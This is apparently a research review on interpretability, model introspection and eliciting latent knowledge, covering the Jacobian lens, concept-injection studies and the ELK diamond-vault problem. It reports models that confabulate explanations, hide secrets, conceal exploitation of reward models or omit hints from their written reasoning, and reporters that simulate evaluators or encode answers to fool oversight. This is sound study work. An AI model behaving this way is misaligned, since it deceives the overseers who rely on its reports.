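The team then subtracted the original model's activations from those of versions fine-tuned to hide a secret word. On a set of test models, 9.2% of the descriptions from the NLA for Qwen2.5-7B included the right word. Further training on analogies and other secret words raised this to 35.8%, but the same approach raised the rate for Gemma-3-12B only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The extra training rewarded the verbalizer for naming the right word, so it again depended on people knowing the answer.

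A harder test used three versions of Qwen that researchers had fine-tuned to give bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read each tool's output, and a grader scored its conclusions from 1 to 5:

| Tool | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activation difference lens, which combines several older methods | 3.55 |
| Activation oracle | 3.18 |
| NLA | 2.67 |
| Questioning the models without seeing inside | 1.80 |

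Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that the NLA's descriptions usually began with a label for the genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the bad advice only in passing. The agent took the recurring labels for the main finding. The team attributes this pattern to the NLA's training, which suggests that a verbalizer's learned style can hide even familiar content. If two models differed by a model-native concept, a reader could well notice only the genre labels.

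Other tools read single words from activations, which can make an ordinary concept look strange. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a model completing a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first identify the object as a black hole. But the Jacobian lens, which ranks single tokens by how strongly an activation favours them in later output, shows only "black".

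Concept Lens uses such tokens as clues. The model completes each clue into possible phrases, such as "black hole" or "black coffee". The method then works out what activation each phrase would produce and compares it with the real one. On 2,400 sentences with an unstated intermediate concept, it ranked the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time using the Jacobian lens and 54.5% using a similar lens, averaged over five models. An earlier method that relies on a fixed list of phrases did so 21.7% of the time. Swapping one phrase's activation pattern for another's also moved the models' answers towards the replacement.

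Gong and colleagues found that the method was limited mainly by its search for candidate phrases. When they added the right phrase to the list themselves, it reached the top ten 80.2% to 98.8% of the time, compared with 23.1% to 61.9% when the method had to find it. A model-native concept might have no accurate short phrase, and nobody would know what to add. The method would still rank the closest phrases, so researchers would have to check whether the best match was accurate.

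## How far can a model explain itself?

People can ask a model what it represents or why it acted, instead of training a second model to read its activations. The answer is of little use unless the relevant information reaches the part of the model that produces the answer and there are words for it. People also need a way to check the answer without relying on what the model says.

A model could lack access to one of its internal concepts even when that concept has a name, or it could have access to a concept that has no name. It can give a fluent answer in either case, so a reader can't detect the problem from the answer alone.

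### Checking an explanation from outside

Suppose a model advises a bank to refuse a loan and explains that the applicant has too much debt. The bank can lower the debt in the application and ask again. If the advice stays the same, the explanation was probably wrong. If the advice changes, debt matters, but perhaps not in the way the model described. For example, the model might be predicting that the bank's staff will worry about the debt and want to hear a refusal.

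To tell these apart, researchers have to look inside the model. They could train a probe to find the pattern that represents the opinion the model predicts the staff will have, then change that pattern and see whether the advice changes too. If the explanation involved something people have no concept for, researchers would need a method that works without labels, such as a sparse autoencoder. Asking the model whether its explanation is true doesn't help, because its reply is another self-explanation.

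Self-explanation therefore still depends on other interpretability tools. It can save a lot of work, though, because testing one suggestion is easier than searching through thousands of features.

### Carrying the one

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, which was the model's answer. But when the researchers asked how it had got there, its reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

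This was a confabulation, even though the model's actual method can be described in plain English: "I estimated the total and worked out the last digit separately." The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately learned to add as training shaped its method into whatever gave the right answers. Asking it to do more sums might never have exposed the mismatch, since both methods give 95.

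People do something similar in experiments on choice blindness. They often fail to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose, and then explain why they chose what they were given. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite these experiments in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* and think that genuine introspection in people is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. If models are similar, a model that can't describe its arithmetic might still be able to describe slower reasoning.

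### Can a model notice a change in its own activations?

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspection:

- The description must be accurate.
- It must depend on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that calls itself a transformer may be right only because it learned the phrase in training.
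- The influence must be internal. A model that works out its state by reading its own earlier output doesn't qualify.
- The model must register the state before describing it. If researchers push a model towards saying "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then just produce the likeliest next word.

Lindsey tested the last condition only indirectly, by asking models whether they noticed anything unusual. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for prompts such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the resulting vector to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

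Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It had to report the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. The released versions of Claude models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection. The injected vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

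In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", as the model's reply to a sentence, then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if Lindsey also added the vector for "bread" to the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as intentional and gave a reason for it. The model's answer about its intention depended on its internal state, but the reason it gave was made up.

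Lindsey also injected random vectors, which have no known meaning. Even at high strength, Opus 4.1 noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials, and it gave them ordinary names. Its answers for random vectors and for reversed concept vectors included "mirror", "water" and "Pennsylvania", with no apparent pattern. This suggests that a model may give an unfamiliar pattern a familiar name instead of reporting that it has no word for it, although a random vector isn't a concept, since the model doesn't use it for anything.

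### Noticing something without knowing what it is

Even when a model names the right concept, it may not have recognised it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The results varied widely with the layer where they injected the vector:

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept |
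|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% |

When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer. If the models had partly recognised the injected concepts, their wrong guesses should have been related to those concepts, but the guesses weren't. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

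On this account, models sometimes name the right concept because the injected vector keeps pushing them towards it as they write. To test this, Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen reported an injection about as often as before, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Correct names also tended to appear later in the reply than wrong ones, as if the vector needed time to overcome the model's tendency to say "apple".

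Some reports of an injection may be another kind of false alarm. At one setting, Qwen also agreed in 29% of trials to an absurd question, whether it felt as though it had hands. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore focused on layers where this was rare, and found that the models still reported their own injections more often than they answered yes to any of the absurd questions.

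Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are more sceptical in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026). They found that models could not reliably distinguish changes to their activations from changes to their input, so the models may only be detecting that something is unusual. They also re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers given only the input did equally well, so success on the test doesn't require access to the activations.

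Other evidence suggests that models can detect more than they report. Lederman and Mahowald found that when the open models denied an injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" by 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection, but the last layers suppressed this preference. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that removing the directions that make a model refuse requests improved detection by about 50%, and adding a vector trained for the purpose improved it by about 75%. So a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks the information.

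But even perfect detection of this kind would only flag an anomaly without explaining it. It might not help much with model-native concepts either. A concept that a model uses all the time isn't an anomaly for that model, so there may be nothing to detect.

### Training models to explain themselves

A model might explain itself better with training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It predicted that behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of it, which suggests that the first model used information the second didn't have. However, Song and colleagues found no advantage of this kind when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's answers matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than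 they matched other models' probabilities. The survey calls the overall evidence mixed.

Predicting one's own behavior is also easier than explaining it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether models can learn to describe their internal representations and mechanisms, and whether they do this better than other models trained to explain them. Lederman and Mahowald list it among several studies showing that training can teach models to report internal states. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) tests small models on tasks where a habit of saying yes doesn't help. Models with at least 2 to 3 billion parameters reliably beat chance, but those with 1 billion did not.

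This kind of training has the same limitation as activation oracles. It requires correct explanations, so the model can practise only on concepts that other tools can already confirm.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This is often a better guide to how they reached the answer than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use each written step to work out the next. But the text can leave out what decided the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers planted hints in prompts, models used the hints but mentioned doing so in only a minority of their written reasoning. Hints are easy to describe, so the models didn't leave them out for lack of words. If a decision depended on a concept with no name, the written reasoning could leave that out too and still look complete.

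### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published a method for finding what a model is in a position to put into words, whether or not it does so. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the activation h at layer ℓ and token t, and the output is the activation in the last layer at the same token or a later one, t′. The lens for layer ℓ is

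J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions. To read an activation h, researchers calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_ℓ h))

The product J_ℓ h estimates what the activation will contribute to the last layer. The norm step rescales it, W_U converts it into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers then read the most probable tokens.

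Averaging over many contexts separates what an activation is about from how the model uses it in a particular prompt. When the model is asked how many legs a spider has, the activation for "spider" makes it more likely to answer "8". On average, the activation mainly makes the model more likely to say "spider".

The team gave a model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each token has its own direction in the activations, called its lens vector. When the team replaced the activation's component along the "spider" vector with an equal amount of the "ant" vector, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, these swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

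### How much of a concept can a model report?

The team wanted to find out how much of a concept's representation a model needs to report it, so they made concept vectors much as Lindsey had. They split each vector into the closest match they could build from 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The match held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, which makes it about a quarter of the vector's length (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

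They then asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Just before it answered, the lens might show "Soccer". The team swapped the model's choice for another item in the category, using either the lens vectors or one of the two parts of the concept vectors, all scaled to the same size:

| What the team swapped | New item among the model's top five answers |
|---|---|
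| Pure lens vectors | 88% |
| The part built from lens vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The 5% fell to zero when the team blocked the remainder from influencing the relevant lens readings in later layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) says that editing the lens would not have changed the answer if the lens only recorded a decision made elsewhere.

Experiments with the lens also suggest that models can sometimes tell what researchers have injected. The team started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, and injected a lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", only while the model read the question. The model then named the right concept in most trials. In a related test, switching off the 1% of attention heads that best relay lens vectors reduced the rate of correct naming from 54% to 9%. The content of an injection can therefore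 persist until the model answers. But the model didn't have to detect the injection, because the team had supplied that claim, and every lens vector already corresponds to a word.

### Why the rest need not be foreign

The experiments don't support the conclusion that the other 93% or so of a concept vector is made of things people have no words for. The lens has one vector per token, so a black hole appears only as "black", and a more diffuse concept might not be recognisable at all. The Anthropic team also found that sparse autoencoder features outside the sayable part mostly dealt with syntax and bookkeeping. As with natural language autoencoders, a share of variance doesn't measure how much of the meaning people could understand.

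Tense and part of speech are the clearest counterexamples. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. Asked to predict the word, the model chose "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. Asked what part of speech would come next, it answered correctly, and adjective-related words appeared at three places in the same passage. Similarly, the word "past" appeared only when the team asked when the events happened, although the model used the right tense either way. Schools have taught both concepts for centuries, yet the model used them without putting them in a form it could say. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore very weak evidence about whether it has a name.

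### When the report and the behaviour come apart

These experiments also reveal a problem with asking a model about itself, which is that the question can change what the model represents. In the task of breaking lines at a fixed width, the lens showed no numbers while Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage, and swapping any count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line break. When the team asked for the length of a line, the model answered "46", and the lens showed numbers at twenty places in the passage. The same swap now changed the answer to "65". When the team asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

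Dehaene and Naccache describe this as the same information moving from an automatic to an accessible form on demand. This is encouraging because it suggests a model can sometimes retrieve information it was using automatically. However, the number the model reports isn't the representation that determines where the line ends, so a correct report can come from a copy the model made in order to answer.

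A model's report can even conflict with its behavior. In one experiment, researchers showed a model a passage in Spanish and swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so its report did not predict the language it would write in.

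A model sometimes leaves out information it could report. The team asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes with no obvious right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the option it preferred less. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The information was in a form the model could report, and ordinary words existed for it, so only an outside check was missing. The lens can provide that check for some concepts. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models and hide that it did so, even on unrelated questions such as a multiplication problem.

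The pattern may differ between models. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. In Ouro-2.6B, the lens showed a passage's language more clearly when the task required it, but in a version fine-tuned for reasoning, the language was always readable. The study also found that uneven spacing between the layers the lenses targeted could make content appear to build up across layers.

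### What a model could do with a nameless concept

In some places, the Anthropic team can't make sense of the lens's top tokens. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without single-token names, or something they have failed to recognise. It would be reasonable to look for model-native concepts in these places, although the lens could show such a concept only as a loose collection of existing tokens.

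A model might use a concept in many kinds of reasoning without having a single word for it. The team found that, in some layers, the sparse autoencoder features closest to the sayable part affected the next MLP step even more strongly than the lens vectors did. They take this as a sign that the lens captures only part of what the model can reason with. A model-native concept could be among the directions the lens misses.

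The model could then describe the concept in a longer phrase, or invent a word. *When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, 2026) provides a little evidence that invented terms can track something real. It reports a moderate correlation (r = 0.44) between Llama's use of "loop" for its own processing and how closely the size of each activation followed the size of the one before. But people would learn nothing from a new word until they had worked out what the model was using it for.

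## How could anyone tell an honest translation from a plausible one?

When a model answers a question that people can't check, the answer might express what the model represents, or it might only be what people would expect to hear. The wording could be the same in both cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked in *Eliciting latent knowledge* how to train a model so that its answers express what it represents even when nobody can check them. This problem is usually called ELK, after the paper's title.

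### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes in the vault camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video they rate highest. Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera.

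The predictor could hardly predict the video correctly in these cases without representing the fake or the screen. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope its answers will also be honest for scenes that people can't judge.

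They want the reporter to be a direct translator, which finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. But they might get a human simulator, which works out what a person who saw the video would believe and reports that.

Christiano's formal version gives the person and the AI a world model each. The person's model has a set of possible histories s, a probability P for each, and a rule for what each history would look like on camera. The AI's model has different histories s′ with probabilities P′, but its rule leads to the same kind of observations. If x is everything observed and q is a question, the reporters calculate

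human simulator: Answer(q, P(s | x))

direct translator: Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | x)))

Here "Answer" turns probabilities for the person's histories into a reply, and c converts the AI's histories into the person's. For example, the AI might track what is at every point in space, while the person only distinguishes whether the diamond is "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" or "abroad". Then c finds the diamond's coordinates and converts them to one of those three locations.

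Even a perfect c leaves things out. If the AI represents bacteria and the person has no such concept, c keeps the fact that Alice is ill but omits the cause. A direct translator can therefore be honest without revealing any model-native concept. This may be acceptable, because events that people can't understand matter to them mainly through consequences they do understand. But solving ELK would not give people a full account of a model's ontology.

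### Why the labels can't decide

Suppose the reporter trains on 10,000 labelled scenes in which the camera always shows what is really there. Then, in a new scene, a thief takes the diamond from behind a screen.

| Scenes | On camera | In the vault | Translator's answer | Simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 in training | Diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| 4,000 in training | No diamond | No diamond | No | No |
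| 1 new scene | Diamond | No diamond | No | Yes |

Training changes the reporter to reduce its errors on the labelled scenes. The translator and the simulator both make no errors on the 10,000 scenes, so they have the same loss, and a million more scenes of the same kind would not change that. They differ only in the new scene, where a planner that relied on the simulator would conclude that the diamond was safe.

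Mistakes in the labels would make the simulator fit the training data better than the translator. If a screen had fooled the labellers in 50 of the training scenes, the simulator would still match every label, while the translator would disagree with 0.5% of them. Researchers could stage 50 thefts behind a screen and label them correctly, so that a reporter that simulated an ordinary viewer would get them wrong. But the reporter could then simulate a viewer who knows about screens and checks for them. It would fail only on tricks that nobody had thought of, which researchers couldn't stage.

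Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one under the AI's model of the world, whether or not it is true. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the AI can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally on the training objective in all conditions simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that doesn't favor any of the equally capable AIs may still produce a simulator, though the proof doesn't establish how likely that is. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers model the world with the same variables, so the problem can arise without any difference in ontology.

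### Why a different ontology could favour the simulator

If both reporters fit the labels, the result depends on which one training finds more easily, and that may be the simpler or faster one. The simulator needs a model of how people interpret what they see, while the translator needs c.

Suppose that a simulator of human reasoning takes 1 million parameters and that the reporter has to answer questions about 100 human concepts. If the AI's ontology is close to ours, each concept might take 1,000 parameters to translate, so the translator needs 100,000 in total and is ten times smaller than the simulator. If each concept corresponds to a complicated pattern in the AI's states and takes 50,000 parameters, the translator needs 5 million and is five times larger than the simulator. As the AI's ontology gets further from ours, the translator can keep growing while the simulator stays the same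 size.

Christiano and colleagues describe several kinds of mismatch between an AI's concepts and people's. An AI might represent atoms where people think of solid objects. It might predict society from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without referring to any individual's beliefs. They worry most about messy mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's categories as abstractions.

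If the AI has only re-encoded human concepts, the translation c is the inverse of that encoding. But if it has dropped a distinction that people draw, as a value-equivalent model can, the AI has no latent knowledge of that distinction to elicit.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues worked through a game in which one player proposes a training method and the other looks for any possible case where it would produce a bad reporter. A counterexample therefore shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, not that it usually fails. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case. Their organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a competition in early 2022 that drew 197 proposals. The center's *ELK prize results* groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them.

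One remedy is to penalise complex reporters. In the example above, the penalty would select the translator only if c took fewer than 1 million parameters.

Penalising computation is more promising. The predictor has already worked out what happened to the diamond, so the translator can look that up, while the simulator has to reason from the video. However, human reasoning about the training scenes might be quick to imitate, and a predictor with 10 trillion variables might be slow to search. Christiano and colleagues think sufficiently hard training questions could still make the translator need less computation than the simulator.

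They also considered penalising reporters that wait for the predictor to finish its video, since a translator could answer as soon as the predictor had worked out the theft. But a thief might first rig the camera, then take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the thief will take it, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

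Researchers could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent. Suppose a thief puts up the screen in one second, then in half a second, and so on, until the tenth attempt is too fast for the camera to catch. A simulator would report nine thefts and then say that the diamond was safe, although almost nothing had changed. Training could penalise such jumps if researchers could measure how much the world had changed. The predictor's activations may not provide this measure, because a small change in them could mean a big change in the world, just as adding "not" reverses a sentence. A reporter might also learn to pass every consistency check people can apply. Christiano and colleagues admit that this could take more work than answering honestly, and they call their counterargument far from watertight.

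In another proposal, researchers change the predictor's state just enough for the reporter to answer one question differently, rerun the later calculations, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. A bad reporter could pass this test by detecting the edit, treating it as a code for the imagined situation, and saying what a person would say about that situation.

The largest group of prizewinners suggested rewarding the reporter for being useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. The simulator's answers reveal nothing about a hidden theft, so they should be less useful. But a reporter could use false answers as a code. Suppose it answers 20 yes/no questions that people can't check, and the true answer to each is "no" 90% of the time. If the questions are unrelated, each true answer carries

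−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

which makes 9.4 bits in total. Answers chosen freely as a code can carry 20 bits, so they could be more useful to the second AI despite telling people nothing. Consistency checks would make such codes harder to use, but some details of a scene, including whether undetectable tampering took place, can always vary without contradicting the video.

Rewarding answers that help a person predict the rest of the video doesn't work either. The simulator bases its answers on the whole predicted video, so it can describe a world that people would expect to produce that video. A person who believed this description would predict the video very well.

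Another proposal is to start with a predictor simple enough to translate easily, then update the reporter in small steps as the predictor improves. This becomes difficult when the predictor adds a fundamentally different way of modelling the world. The reporter then needs a new way to translate that part, and training might add a simulator there instead because it is easier to learn. Whether the reporter answers honestly could then depend on how the predictor stores the answer.

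Finally, researchers could train on judgements from increasingly careful evaluators and hope the model extrapolates to a perfect one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes a similar approach. It tells a language model during training how good the oversight is, then tries to draw on the model's knowledge of an ideal evaluator after deployment. The Alignment Research Center objects that a model could learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in training but can still be fooled. If the training data includes each evaluator's quality, the model might treat a level it has never seen as a data error.

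### Making the teacher's answers come out true

A translator assigns words to patterns in the predictor's activations, much as an interpretation in logic assigns meanings to symbols. Many interpretations can make the same set of sentences true. Training only checks that the teacher's answers are true under the translator's interpretation, so the translator may learn one that has little to do with what the predictor represents.

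Suppose each scene produces 20,000 activation numbers, and the lists for the 10,000 training scenes are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for any set of 10,000 yes/no labels, even random ones, some weighted sum of the numbers matches every label. The translator could take any such sum to mean "diamond".

New scenes would expose most of these arbitrary fits. But only scenes with tampering that people couldn't see would expose a reporter that translates the predictor's representation of "a person would believe there is a diamond" as "there is a diamond." This reporter does translate something in the predictor, and all 10,000 of its training answers are correct, but it behaves like a human simulator.

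Interventions might help separate the two meanings. Changing the predictor's representation of the diamond's location should change what it predicts will be visible when the thief opens the bag, while changing its representation of human belief should change what it predicts people will say. One suggestion is to train the reporter on interpretability researchers' findings, with the researchers also following each concept from when it first appears in training. This would encourage the reporter to use information about how the predictor works, but the reporter would copy the researchers' mistakes, and the training might not help with concepts they couldn't interpret.

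### What the experiments test

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what language models know without using any labels. They turned each question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then trained a probe on the activations to give the statements probabilities p₊ and p₋ that minimised

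(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. Averaged over five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%.

The team also put questions with wrong answers in the prompt. Most models were not misled, but one model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model did not fall, which suggested that the method could find knowledge the model wasn't using in its answers.

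Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula is not specific to knowledge. Any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest fits perfectly, because setting p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h makes both terms zero.

In practice, when the team added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews, the methods often sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. When the team added the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods detected her opinion instead of what the model knew, which is very close to the worry about human simulators.

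In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues studied models designed to be unreliable. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), probes could recover correct answers from these models' activations even when their outputs were wrong. The 2026 paper trains a second persona inside the model to reveal such knowledge, instead of using a probe or a separate verbalizer.

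More recently, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that use no labels with methods that learn from easy questions and are meant to generalise to hard ones, and found none reliable. On maths problems, most lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods' answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Canavan and colleagues point out that failures like these could go unnoticed in real use, where nobody has the right answers to check against.

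In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes for truth at every layer of four models. In one model, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" got negated statements almost exactly backwards in layers 4 to 10, but classified them well in the middle layers. This may help explain why earlier truth probes failed on negations. Even the better probes worked mainly for recalled facts and broke down when the model had to keep track of intermediate results, as in counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

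In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Several techniques helped uncover the fact.

None of these experiments tests a real mismatch between a model's ontology and a human one. In all of them, people can easily state the hidden fact, and the researchers already knew it. The experiments show that finding one human concept among others can be hard, and that a model may hold information it doesn't report. They provide little evidence about a model whose states don't correspond to human concepts in any simple way. Othello-GPT comes slightly closer, but converting its "mine" and "yours" into black and white takes a single multiplication.

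A better test could use a simulated vault whose true state the researchers know. The labellers would see only the camera's view, and the training scenes would include no hidden thefts. Researchers could then train predictors with increasingly unfamiliar ontologies and use hidden thefts to find out when the reporter starts simulating the labellers' judgments instead of translating the predictor's concepts.

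### Could translation be easy where it matters?

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that models may mostly use the same concepts as people, and note that optimists expect a reporter trained on easy questions to generalise honestly to hard ones. Language models give this view some support. Predicting text about diamonds, thieves and cameras requires those concepts, so c might only have to point to existing representations. If natural abstractions exist, even models trained on other data may share many of our concepts. The questions people most need answered are also often ordinary ones, such as whether the diamond is in the room or whether anyone is in danger.

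This is a fairly strong reply for current language models and everyday questions. But human text also teaches a model what people believe and would say, so a simulator might only need to point to existing representations too. Training on text could therefore remove the advantage that a strange ontology gives the simulator without making the translator more likely. Verbalizers can describe the general theme of an activation, but this doesn't settle the question, because a reader could often guess the theme from the text alone.

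A model may also have a human concept without using it for the decision in question, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it reported the length of a line.

The optimistic reply is weakest for systems that learn mainly from their own actions and observations, as the predictor in the vault might. Engineers could attach a language model with a precise concept of "diamond", but they would still have to connect that concept to the right states in the predictor.

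## Can people learn concepts that only a machine has?

People might be able to learn a concept that only a model has. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues found new concepts in the program and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their final account is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

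### Finding candidates in AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut's team compared the continuation AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse ones from the same search. They looked for a direction in the network's activations that was stronger along the preferred line at every step. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one, they searched for the vector v with the smallest

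|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Keeping the sum small tends to produce vectors with few non-zero entries. A list of zeros would meet the condition trivially, so the search has to exclude it. The team reversed the inequality for plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. They also added worse lines that branched off later, so fewer vectors could fit by accident.

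This search needs no human labels. The team ran it on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, chose different moves, because the concepts behind such moves had probably emerged late in training. They concentrated on layers where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activations than human games did. In layer 19, for example, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

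Most of the candidates were useless, so the team applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero. In the positions illustrating the concept, it chose the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on the concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

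This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, but that doesn't mean 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable. A candidate could also fail because it was noise, applied to only one position, or was something earlier versions of AlphaZero already had.

The other filter tested for novelty. The team tried to rebuild each vector from the main directions in the activations for human games, then from the same number of directions for AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 1.7% of the original ones passed both filters. Because the novelty filter compares games, it could pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely play, perhaps because it is risky or takes too long to calculate.

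### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The team never told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying | Change in percentage points |
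|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, they went from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because changes like these, adding up to 11 puzzles, imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if we treat the concepts as independent. The gain would then be less than three standard errors above zero, not seven. It is still probably not just luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error suggests.

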